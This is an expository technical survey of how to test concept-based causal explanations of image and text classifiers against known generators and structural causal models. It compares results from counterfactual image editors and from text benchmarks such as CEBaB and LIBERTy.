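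Checking estimated effects against a known generator requires setting one concept while leaving the rest unchanged, which can fail when concepts exclude one another. For example, if "bald" and "blond hair" are separate concepts, do(blond hair = 1) sometimes requires a bald person with blond hair. A generator would still return a picture, but it's unclear what the classifier's response would mean. Goyal and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating the colour of a digit as a single concept with 13 possible values.

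They estimate the effect with a VAE whose decoder receives the concept, the class label and a latent code. There are two versions:

- Dec-CaCE draws a random code, decodes it with and without the concept, and averages the difference in the classifier's output over many codes.
- EncDec-CaCE encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped, and compares the classifier's output on the result with its output on the original. This version can explain a chosen image.

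### Bars, rooms and digits

The first test uses the single bars described earlier, with colour as the concept. In the second, more realistic test, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object from another photograph onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose two easily confused rooms because classifiers tended to ignore the object when the classes were easy to tell apart. In both tests they varied how often the concept appeared in each class and trained a new classifier each time. The "observed gap" is the difference without any intervention, as in the plane example.

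| Images | Concept present in class 1 / class 2 | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
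| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Dec-CaCE is never off by more than about 0.06, while the observed gap is always too large. TCAV scores ranged from 0.72 to 1.00, and the score was 0.76 even when the true effect was zero. (TCAV uses a different scale, so we can't subtract one number from the other.)

EncDec-CaCE often recovers only about half of the true effect, and in one case almost none of it. One possible reason is that it compares an original image with a decoded one, so any change from encoding and decoding counts towards the effect. Comparing the edited image with an unedited reconstruction would remove this problem. Another possible reason is that the latent code retains some of the old colour.

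In a third test, each handwritten digit had its own typical colour. The score, which can't exceed 0.2, was the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. The true effects lay between 0.058 and 0.094, and both estimators came within 0.005 of them. The observed gap was about 0.06 too high each time.

These results are good, but the tests were favourable to the method. The researchers had correlated the concept only with the class, and the VAE received the class as a separate input. In the plane pictures, this would be like giving the generator a label for the plane shape. The tests did not include a case where the generator has no label for the confounder.

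On CelebA, Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect of blond hair on a gender classifier. They had no true effect to compare with, so they used an estimate from a second learned generator, StarGAN, instead. EncDec-CaCE was within 0.01 of the StarGAN estimate in all five settings, while Dec-CaCE differed by up to 0.09. This reverses the two methods' ranking on the bars and rooms, probably because the researchers also applied the EncDec-CaCE formula to StarGAN's images, so those two estimates may share errors.

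### Three tests of a generator

Even when the true effects are unknown, one can test whether a generator makes the requested change and no other. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) propose three such tests in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. Below, $\mathrm{edit}(x,c,c')$ is the image that results from changing the concepts of $x$ from $c$ to $c'$.

- **Composition:** if nothing changes, the picture should stay the same, so $\mathrm{edit}(x,c,c)=x$. A generator that blurs every face it processes fails.
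- **Effectiveness:** the edited picture should have the concepts $c'$. A generator that returns every picture unchanged fails.
- **Reversibility:** changing the concepts and then changing them back should restore the original, so $\mathrm{edit}(\mathrm{edit}(x,c,c'),c',c)=x$. A generator that turns brown hair grey and then turns it back to blond fails.

Monteiro and colleagues ran the tests on coloured digits. They included two deliberately bad editors, one that returns its input and one that draws a new random digit with the right concepts. They also tested a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The composition and reversibility errors below are pixel differences.

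| Editor | Composition error | Correct digit after changing the digit | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Draws a new random digit | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| VAE | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| GAN | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

An editor that leaves every image unchanged gets a perfect score on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore calls the tests inconclusive unless one model is clearly better on all three. Repeating a test can also reveal errors that build up gradually. After ten rounds that should have changed nothing, the VAE's composition error had grown to 17.4, almost as large as if it had drawn a new digit.

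Correlated concepts are harder for the generator to change separately. When every digit in the training data had its own narrow range of colours, changing the digit also disturbed the colour, and the colour error rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of the colour scale. Monteiro and colleagues then resampled the training pictures to make digit and colour as independent as possible. This lowered the error only to 6.4%, because some combinations of digit and colour never occurred. Resampling can work much better when a few pictures break the correlation. When 1% of the digits had random colours, it lowered the error to 2.3%.

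Measuring effectiveness also requires a way to read the concepts off the edited picture, usually another neural network, which can learn the same correlations as the generator. With 1% random colours, a digit reader trained on the correlated data was right 90.7% of the time on uncorrelated digits, against 99.2% for one trained on uncorrelated data. Resampling raised the first figure to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so a mediocre reader may be good enough for choosing between generators, though less so for estimating an effect.

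An editor can pass all three tests and still change something it wasn't asked to change. Suppose that whenever it adds or removes sky, it also switches the plane between red and blue, and the plane's colour isn't on the list of concepts. It passes because it returns the original image when no change is requested, adds the sky when asked, and restores the old colour when it removes the sky again. If the classifier responds to red planes, the explanation will wrongly attribute the colour's effect to the sky. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test, which compares changing several concepts one at a time with changing them all at once, but this editor would pass that too.

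### Digits with known equations

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, could compare edited pictures with true counterfactuals. A deep structural causal model is an SCM that uses neural networks for its equations. They tested theirs on Morpho-MNIST, which provides tools for measuring and altering handwritten digits. They made thicker strokes brighter, using these equations for thickness $t$, brightness $i$ and image $X$:

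$$t := 0.5 + U_t,\qquad i := 191\,\sigma(0.5\,U_i + 2t - 5) + 64,$$
$$X := \text{SetIntensity}(\text{SetThickness}(U_X;t);i).$$

Here $U_t$ follows a gamma distribution with mean 2, $U_i$ is standard normal, $U_X$ is a random MNIST digit, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function.

Suppose a digit has thickness 2.5 and brightness 180, and we want to know what it would have looked like with thickness 3. At thickness 2.5, the term $2t-5$ is zero, so a brightness of 180 requires the noise term $0.5\,U_i$ to be 0.44. Keeping this noise and setting $t$ to 3 gives a brightness of $191\,\sigma(1.44)+64 = 218$. The program then redraws the same digit with the new thickness and brightness. Setting the brightness instead would leave the thickness at 2.5, because no arrow runs from brightness to thickness.

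Pawlowski and colleagues trained three models and used each to increase the thickness by 2. The numbers are mean absolute differences from the true counterfactual pictures:

| Assumed graph | Error |
|---|---|
| Neither thickness nor brightness affects the image | 41.6 |
| Both affect the image, but thickness doesn't affect brightness | 31.8 |
| The true graph | 17.6 |

The first model leaves the picture unchanged, so 41.6 is roughly the score for doing nothing. The second makes the strokes thicker without making them brighter. Adding the missing arrow removes almost half of the second model's error.

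The remaining error of 17.6 can't come from the graph. Some of it comes from imperfect reconstruction, since the same model had an error of 4.4 when it only reproduced a digit. The size of the change may account for much of the rest. Thickness has a standard deviation of about 0.63 in these data, so an increase of 2 is more than three standard deviations, and few training images had strokes that thick.

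### What a wrong arrow does to the picture

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) extended this kind of test to four graphs over digit, thickness, brightness, stroke colour and background colour. It compared three ways of setting the other concepts after one has changed: keeping them fixed, adjusting them to fit the observed correlations, or following the graph's arrows. In one dataset, the digit affects both colours. The scores below measure how well the colour in the edited picture fits the true distribution (higher is better).

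| Change | Keep fixed | Follow correlations | Follow arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New digit: does the stroke colour adjust? | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| New stroke colour: does the background stay the same? | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |

The causal method, which follows the arrows, does well in both rows, while each of the other two methods fails in one. Ibrahim and colleagues then reversed the arrows in the model for a dataset in which thickness affects brightness. The causal method now did as badly as the worse of the other two in every case. With the arrow reversed, changing the thickness fails to change the brightness, and changing the brightness wrongly changes the thickness. So a wrong graph can remove the whole advantage of using a graph. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) has a similar weakness, since it estimates the graph from pictures and uses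 that graph to decide which variables to keep fixed.

A smaller mistake in the graph does more limited damage. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) includes a test on drawings of a pendulum and its shadow, where the laws of optics determine the shadow's length and position. After the researchers moved the light, the error in the shadow's length was 0.051 with the correct graph, 0.104 with an incorrect one and 0.235 with no graph. The error in the shadow's position was 0.033 with either graph. The error in length was still 0.036 when the researchers supplied the true values of all the concepts, so this part must come from the image generator or from the network that measures the shadow.

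### How the generators compare

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and a hierarchical VAE, which has latent factors at several levels of detail. The datasets were Morpho-MNIST, CelebA faces and brain scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. *Causal-Adapter* later used the same benchmark for faces and scans. It keeps a large text-to-image model frozen and trains a smaller network that controls which concepts appear in the images.

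Composition error in this table is LPIPS, a distance between pictures that matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well a classifier finds the requested concept in the edited pictures.

| Measure | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN | Causal-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: composition error | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.049 | – |
| Digits: correct digit after changing it | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% | – |
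| Faces: composition error | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 | 0.017 |
| Faces: F1 for age after changing it | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Scans: composition error | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 | 0.035 |
| Scans: error in ventricle volume after changing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The hierarchical VAE was clearly the best of the first three. But it can reconstruct pictures so well that the requested concepts don't affect its output, a problem that *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) also discusses. For faces, Melistas and colleagues had to train it further against classifiers that check for the concepts, and it still failed on faces of 256 by 256 pixels.

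Newer generators work on higher-resolution face images. On CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, *Causal-Adapter* reached an F1 of 0.99 for adding or removing glasses, compared with 0.97 for the method in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) and 0.65 for the hierarchical VAE. The reversibility error was 0.049 for *Causal-Adapter* and 0.185 for the semantic abduction method.

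The most recent comparison, *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), uses the same frozen image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, in two ways. "Inversion" runs the generator backwards to find the noise that would have produced the picture, then forwards again with the new concepts. "Direct editing" moves the picture by the difference between what the generator would do under the new concepts and under the old ones, without first finding the noise. In the table, LPIPS is the distance between the original and the edited picture.

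| Method | Age: F1 / LPIPS | Beard: F1 / LPIPS | Baldness: F1 / LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| Direct editing | 0.87 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Causal-Adapter | 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.24 |

Direct editing is much better than inversion for age because it makes the change equally well and disturbs the face far less. For baldness, it makes almost no change, so its low LPIPS doesn't show that it edits well. On brain scans, inversion produced 82% of the requested change in ventricle volume, and direct editing produced 47%. But when Vishnubhatla and colleagues changed the volume and then changed it back, the distance from the original scan was 0.43 with inversion and 0.05 with direct editing.

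No method in this comparison is best at everything, and scores from different studies are hard to compare. For example, the hierarchical VAE's F1 for age was 0.65 in Melistas and colleagues' benchmark but 0.25 here.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues also report a failure that didn't show up in their scores. A smaller generator they had trained from scratch returned similar faces for many different people. The faces had the requested concept and were about as far from the originals as one would expect from a real edit. Someone has to compare several results side by side to notice the failure.

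### Three sources of error

Good generated images are useful here only as a means to a correct explanation. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) points out that researchers had trained accurate causal generators but had not tried using them to explain image classifiers. An effect estimated with such a generator can be wrong for three reasons. Suppose the classifier for the plane pictures uses only the plane's shape, so the correct effect of the sky is zero.

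- **The graph is wrong.** It has an arrow from sky to plane shape, so the generator draws more planes when it adds sky, as instructed. The estimate is 0.8.
- **The generator changes too much.** The graph is right, but adding sky also adds a plane to one in ten of the pictures that had none. Half the pictures had none, so the estimate is 0.05.
- **The network sees unnatural images.** The generator adds only sky but leaves a smudge, which the classifier takes for a plane in one in ten of the pictures without one. The estimate is again 0.05.

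The last two errors give the same number but need different checks. A plane detector would find the extra planes, but it might not react to the smudge. The tests differ in what they can find:

| Test | Wrong graph | Generator changes too much | Network reacts to unnatural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with true counterfactual pictures | Yes | Yes | Only if the network also classifies both pictures |
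| Compare with true direct effects on the network | No, the other concepts stay fixed | Yes, if it alters the effect | Yes, but mixed with the generator's other errors |
| Composition | No | Only damage that occurs when no concept changes | Only if the network also classifies the result |
| Effectiveness | No, the graph sets the target | Yes, for concepts on the list | No |
| Reversibility | No | Only changes that the generator doesn't undo | No |

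Like Komanduri and Wu's score, effectiveness can't detect a wrong graph, because the expected changes for both come from that graph.

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. It can show that a generator's pictures are blurred, but it doesn't measure how a particular classifier responds to them. A generator can also get a good FID by changing the picture very little. In Vishnubhatla and colleagues' comparison, the hierarchical VAE had the best FID (2.2) and the worst F1 after a change of age.

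The removal test on clothes uses a more direct baseline, which checks the network's predictions on unedited reconstructions. But this baseline can miss artefacts that appear only when a concept changes. Such artefacts are a particular risk when researchers train the generator against classifiers, as Melistas and colleagues did for faces. *Causal-Adapter* reports that the hierarchical VAE trained this way produced artefacts that reflect the classifiers' biases.

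### From synthetic images to photographs

If a method fails on coloured digits, there is little reason to trust it on photographs. Passing shows that the method can work when researchers know every cause of the image and have exact labels for the ones that matter, conditions that photographs rarely meet. Some synthetic tests are even easier. In the Shapes3D images, which Monteiro and colleagues also used, six known factors determine every pixel. A generator can therefore do well by producing a new image from the labels alone, without using the original, but this approach would be useless for faces.

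Counterfactuals for real medical images can be wrong even when the assumed graph is plausible. Ibrahim and colleagues applied their three methods to chest X-rays, assuming that fluid around the lungs reduces lung volume. Under this assumption, changing lung volume should not affect the fluid. Yet with the causal method, the predicted presence of fluid flipped in about 30% of cases. They had no true counterfactual X-rays and relied on predictors to read the results, so some of the flips could be prediction errors.

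Another option is to plant a known bias in the classifier. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers of the same disease on data with most of the diseased men and healthy women removed, so that sex predicted the disease. It also planted biases related to age and added a fixed amount to the scores of female patients. For each X-ray, it generated 16 versions with different ages and sexes. As the biases were strengthened, the average loss on the generated versions rose in an average of 8.7 of 9 steps, compared with 6.3 of 9 for the ordinary loss on real images. So the generated images can help rank classifiers by bias, but the test doesn't show whether the estimated size of the bias is right.

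For some concepts, one can photograph the real counterfactual, such as the same person with and without glasses, but nobody can do this for age or sex. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second brain scan, taken a few years later, as an approximate counterfactual for age. This approximation depends on their causal graph for brain scans being correct, and the later scan also reflects anything else that happened to the person in between.

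## Do concept effects match the truth on text with a known causal model?

Anyone can rewrite a restaurant review so that it praises the waiter instead of criticising him, whereas nobody can photograph a person at an age they haven't reached. Researchers who explain text classifiers first treated such rewritten texts as the truth. More recently, they have written down the equations behind the text and used them to compute what should change.

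### Reviews rewritten by hand

The earlier standard is *CEBaB* (2022), by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. They took restaurant reviews from OpenTable and had people edit each one to change a single concept (food, service, ambiance or noise). The change in a classifier's output between the original and the edited review is the reference effect for that concept. An explanation method has to estimate this effect from the original review alone.

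Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used these reviews in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* to compare two kinds of method for estimating a concept's effect. In one, a language model rewrites the review to give the concept a new value. The other, matching, searches real reviews for a similar one that has the new value. The error score is the average of three distances between the estimated and reference effects, and 0 is perfect. Across five classifiers and 24 concept changes, rewriting had an error of 0.28 to 0.32, while the best matching method had 0.52 and picking a review at random had 0.66.

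However, the reference is only approximate. An editor changes a few words, but a customer who had received better service might have written a different review from the first sentence on. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that language models edit short texts much as people do, so a benchmark of human edits mainly rewards imitating the editors. A second test by Gat and colleagues fits this explanation. They had GPT-4 edit tweets to change the writer's apparent age, gender or job, and used the results as the reference. ChatGPT's rewrites again did better than the best matching method (0.39 against 0.59).

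The reviews in *CEBaB* are also short. Its causal graph has no arrows between the four concepts, so editing one concept never requires changing another.

### From equations to a text

Toker and colleagues write a structural causal model for the concepts and use GPT-4o to turn the concept values into text. In their disease data, each patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza with equal probability. The disease $Y$ influences seven symptoms, each of which is absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). Light sensitivity $L$ and nasal congestion $N$ also influence headache $H$:

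$$L := r\big(0.9\cdot\mathbf 1[Y=\text{migraine}] + U_L\big),$$
$$H := r\big(0.7\cdot\mathbf 1[Y=\text{migraine}] + 0.4\cdot\mathbf 1[Y=\text{sinusitis}] + 0.3L + 0.3N + U_H\big).$$

The function $r$ rounds to the nearest whole number and keeps the result between 0 and 2. The noise terms are normally distributed.

Suppose a migraine patient has strong light sensitivity, no congestion and $U_H = 0.3$. The sum for headache is $0.7 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.6$, so the headache is strong. What would this patient have written without the light sensitivity?

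1. Keep the noise. The program recorded every noise term when it created the patient, so it doesn't have to infer them. It also keeps two pieces of text that serve as noise: a persona, with facts about the patient's job, hobby and family or friends, and a template that outlines the post.
2. Set light sensitivity to 0. This replaces its equation, so $U_L$ no longer matters.
3. Recompute the symptoms that depend on it. The sum for headache is now $0.7 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.0$, so the headache becomes mild.
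4. Have GPT-4o write a new post from the new symptoms and the old persona and template.
5. Run the classifier on both posts. If its probability for migraine falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the reference effect for that class is −0.3.

| Variable | Noise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Kept | Migraine | Migraine |
| Light sensitivity | No longer used | Strong | Absent |
| Headache | Kept, 0.3 | Strong | Mild |
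| Congestion and the other four symptoms | Kept | – | Unchanged |
| Post | Persona and template kept | First version | New version |

The new post is a structural counterfactual because it follows from the model's equations and the recorded noise. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always chooses the most probable next piece of text. Otherwise, random word choices would add noise that the program couldn't record and keep.

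There are three datasets, with texts of about 310 to 350 words:

| Dataset | Text | Label | Other concepts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, such as department and age | 1,317 |
| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| Job applications | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant, in three levels | 8, such as gender and education | 998 |

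In the first and third, the label is an effect of the other concepts. In the disease data, it is their cause.

### Getting the order right

An explanation can misjudge the size of every effect and still correctly show that a hiring model depends more on gender than on experience. Gat and colleagues call this property order-faithfulness. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be a method's scores for two concept changes, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be their true causal concept effects. The method is order-faithful if, for every such pair,

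$$\mathbb{E}[S_1] > \mathbb{E}[S_2] \iff \Delta_1 > \Delta_2.$$

They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always have this property. The proof depends largely on their definition of "approximate", which requires the classifier's output on the approximate text to equal its output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. Individual errors can be large, but because they average zero, the expected score equals the true effect and the order must be right.

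In practice they may not cancel. Suppose the true effect on the output is 0.40 for removing light sensitivity and 0.30 for removing dizziness. If a language model leaves a mention of bright light in a third of its rewrites, and those rewrites have no effect, the estimate for light sensitivity falls to about 0.27. Dizziness then ranks first, and generating more rewrites the same way won't correct the order.

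In the restaurant reviews, much of the error seems to remain after averaging several rewrites of the same review. Gat and colleagues averaged ten rewrites of each review instead of using one. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, this would have reduced the straight-line distance from the reference effect by about 68%. With their best rewriting model, the distance fell by about 15%. Some of the remaining error may come from the human edits used as the reference, and some may cancel out across reviews.

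Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, replace the condition that errors cancel with a condition on their size. Their method explains models of time series, such as heart recordings. A sparse autoencoder encodes the series as concepts, and a decoder turns the changed concepts back into a series. If the average absolute error of the counterfactual outputs is at most $\epsilon$, each estimated effect can be off by at most $\epsilon$, apart from a reconstruction error that is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. So

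$$\text{estimated gap} \ge (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2) - 2\epsilon,$$

and the order is certain to be right if $\epsilon$ is less than half the true gap. With true effects of 0.40 and 0.30, the limit is 0.05:

| Largest error | Worst-case estimates | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.36 and 0.34 | Correct |
| 0.08 | 0.32 and 0.38 | Reversed |

An error of 0.08 is small compared with either effect, but not with the gap between them. Some real gaps are tiny. Toker and colleagues measured the total change in a DeBERTa classifier's disease probabilities and found 0.398 for headache and 0.395 for congestion. The guarantee would cover the order of these two only if the error were below 0.0015, although the order of effects this close would not matter to a user.

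Neither proof shows that a particular method meets its condition, and checking that requires the true effects. The faithfulness score that Oublal and colleagues use in their main experiments measures how much the output changes when they switch off the relevant concepts. A decoder that produced unnatural series could also score well.

### Which methods came closest?

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned three small ones (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on 1,500 texts per dataset, and these predicted the label correctly 49% to 74% of the time. The other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, received only instructions. The explanation methods came from four families:

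- **Rewriting:** Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text to change the concept.
- **Matching:** the method averages over the three most similar texts that have the new concept value. Five versions measure similarity in different ways.
- **Erasure:** LEACE removes all information about a concept that a linear classifier could read off the model's activations.
- **Attribution:** ConceptShap uses Shapley values to divide credit among concept directions obtained with TCAV. It ranks concepts for a whole dataset, not for single texts.

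In the next table, "order" is the share of comparisons in which the explanation matches the reference on which of two changes raises a class's probability more. A perfect method would have an error of 0 and an order score of 1.

| Method | Error | Order | Error, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa fine-tuned on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
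| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Erasure (disease data, fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The best method's lead depends on the model being explained. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same label and, as expected, explains the DeBERTa classifier best. For Llama, its average error over the three datasets is 0.41, against 0.42 for both the sentence encoder and DeBERTa without fine-tuning.

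The available texts also limit how well matching works. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the collection of reviews, the error of their own matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Toker and colleagues set aside only 500 texts per dataset for the explanation methods, so a larger collection might reduce the errors without changing the methods.

Rewriting did best on the restaurant reviews, but here it did worse than every matching method. Its order score of only 0.10 for Llama on the diseases suggests that ties count as errors and lower the average. An average of 0.49 may therefore be better than chance, even though random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

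Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models editing by rules of thumb instead of following the equations. If this refers to the arrows between concepts, it can't be the whole explanation. Rewriting had its largest error on the disease data (0.67, compared with 0.47 for the interviews and 0.52 for the applications), where five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so a correct edit usually changes only one symptom. Writing style may also matter, because GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the edits.

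A better prompt probably wouldn't have changed the result. Of four prompts tested on the job applications, the one used in the main experiments had an error of 0.57 and the best had 0.54, while the leading matching method had an error of 0.28 for the same three classifiers.

When ranking concepts over a whole dataset, the leading matching method put 78% to 88% of pairs in the right order. ConceptShap got 33% to 45% right, which is worse than the 50% expected from random ordering. This is further evidence against relying on TCAV directions when concepts are correlated, though the Shapley step may also have contributed to the errors.

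### The language model inside the benchmark

The concept values in these counterfactuals are exact, but GPT-4o generates the text that expresses them, so Toker and colleagues call the counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold.

One of the benchmark's printed examples changes an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium and keeps every other concept the same. The new statement also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the original didn't. If a classifier then rates the applicant higher, the benchmark counts the whole increase as an effect of socioeconomic status.

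If GPT-4o usually adds such achievements for richer applicants, they are part of the concept's effect in this artificial world, though not necessarily in the real one. If it added them by chance, their effect on the prediction will tend to cancel in averages over many texts, but it still distorts the individual effects used to compute the table above. One could estimate the size of such chance effects by changing an irrelevant word in GPT-4o's instructions while keeping all the concepts fixed, then measuring how much the prediction changes.

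GPT-4o also sometimes leaves out concepts that a text is meant to express. Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts and found 100% of the intended concept values in the disease posts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the job applications. An intervention on a concept that is missing from the text can't have its intended effect.

Concepts that do appear in the text may be too easy to find. The instructions for the job applications require GPT-4o to mention every concept explicitly, and one application includes the phrase "my medium socioeconomic background". Classifiers trained on 500 texts recovered the concept values with 90% to 96% accuracy. Matching on predicted concepts would probably be harder with real applications, where people reveal this information indirectly.

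Toker and colleagues respond that the equations don't have to describe the world, because the benchmark measures how a given model reacts to given texts. This is a good defence of the reference effects, which are changes in the model's output. But it doesn't show that the method with the lowest error on the benchmark would also have the lowest error on texts written by people.

### The data's graph and the model's reasoning

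In the causal graph of the disease data, the arrows run from disease to symptoms to text to prediction. Removing a patient's light sensitivity doesn't cure the migraine, so the true effect of light sensitivity on the disease is zero. Yet a good classifier should change its prediction, because light sensitivity is evidence of migraine. When light sensitivity changed, GPT-4o's three class probabilities moved by a total of 0.88 on average, out of a maximum of 2. The model infers the disease from the symptoms, against the direction of the arrows in the data. A graph of that inference, like those that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues draw for the same dataset, is therefore different from the causal graph of the data.

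The data's graph also determines which other concepts change, so the benchmark's reference effects are total effects. For the patient in the worked example, removing the light sensitivity would change the prediction of a classifier that uses only whether the headache is strong.

The difference between total and direct effects also matters for bias. Toker and colleagues find that Llama and GPT-4o react less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models do, and suggest that training against bias is the reason. But in the equations for job applications, gender directly affects only education. GPT-4o's reaction to gender was 56% as large as gender's effect on the true label, and its reaction to education was 50% as large as education's effect. A weak reaction to education could therefore explain both numbers. In the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of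 the other four models (0.72, against a true effect of 0.48). Testing whether GPT-4o uses an applicant's gender would require changing the gender while holding education fixed, which the benchmark's equations make possible.
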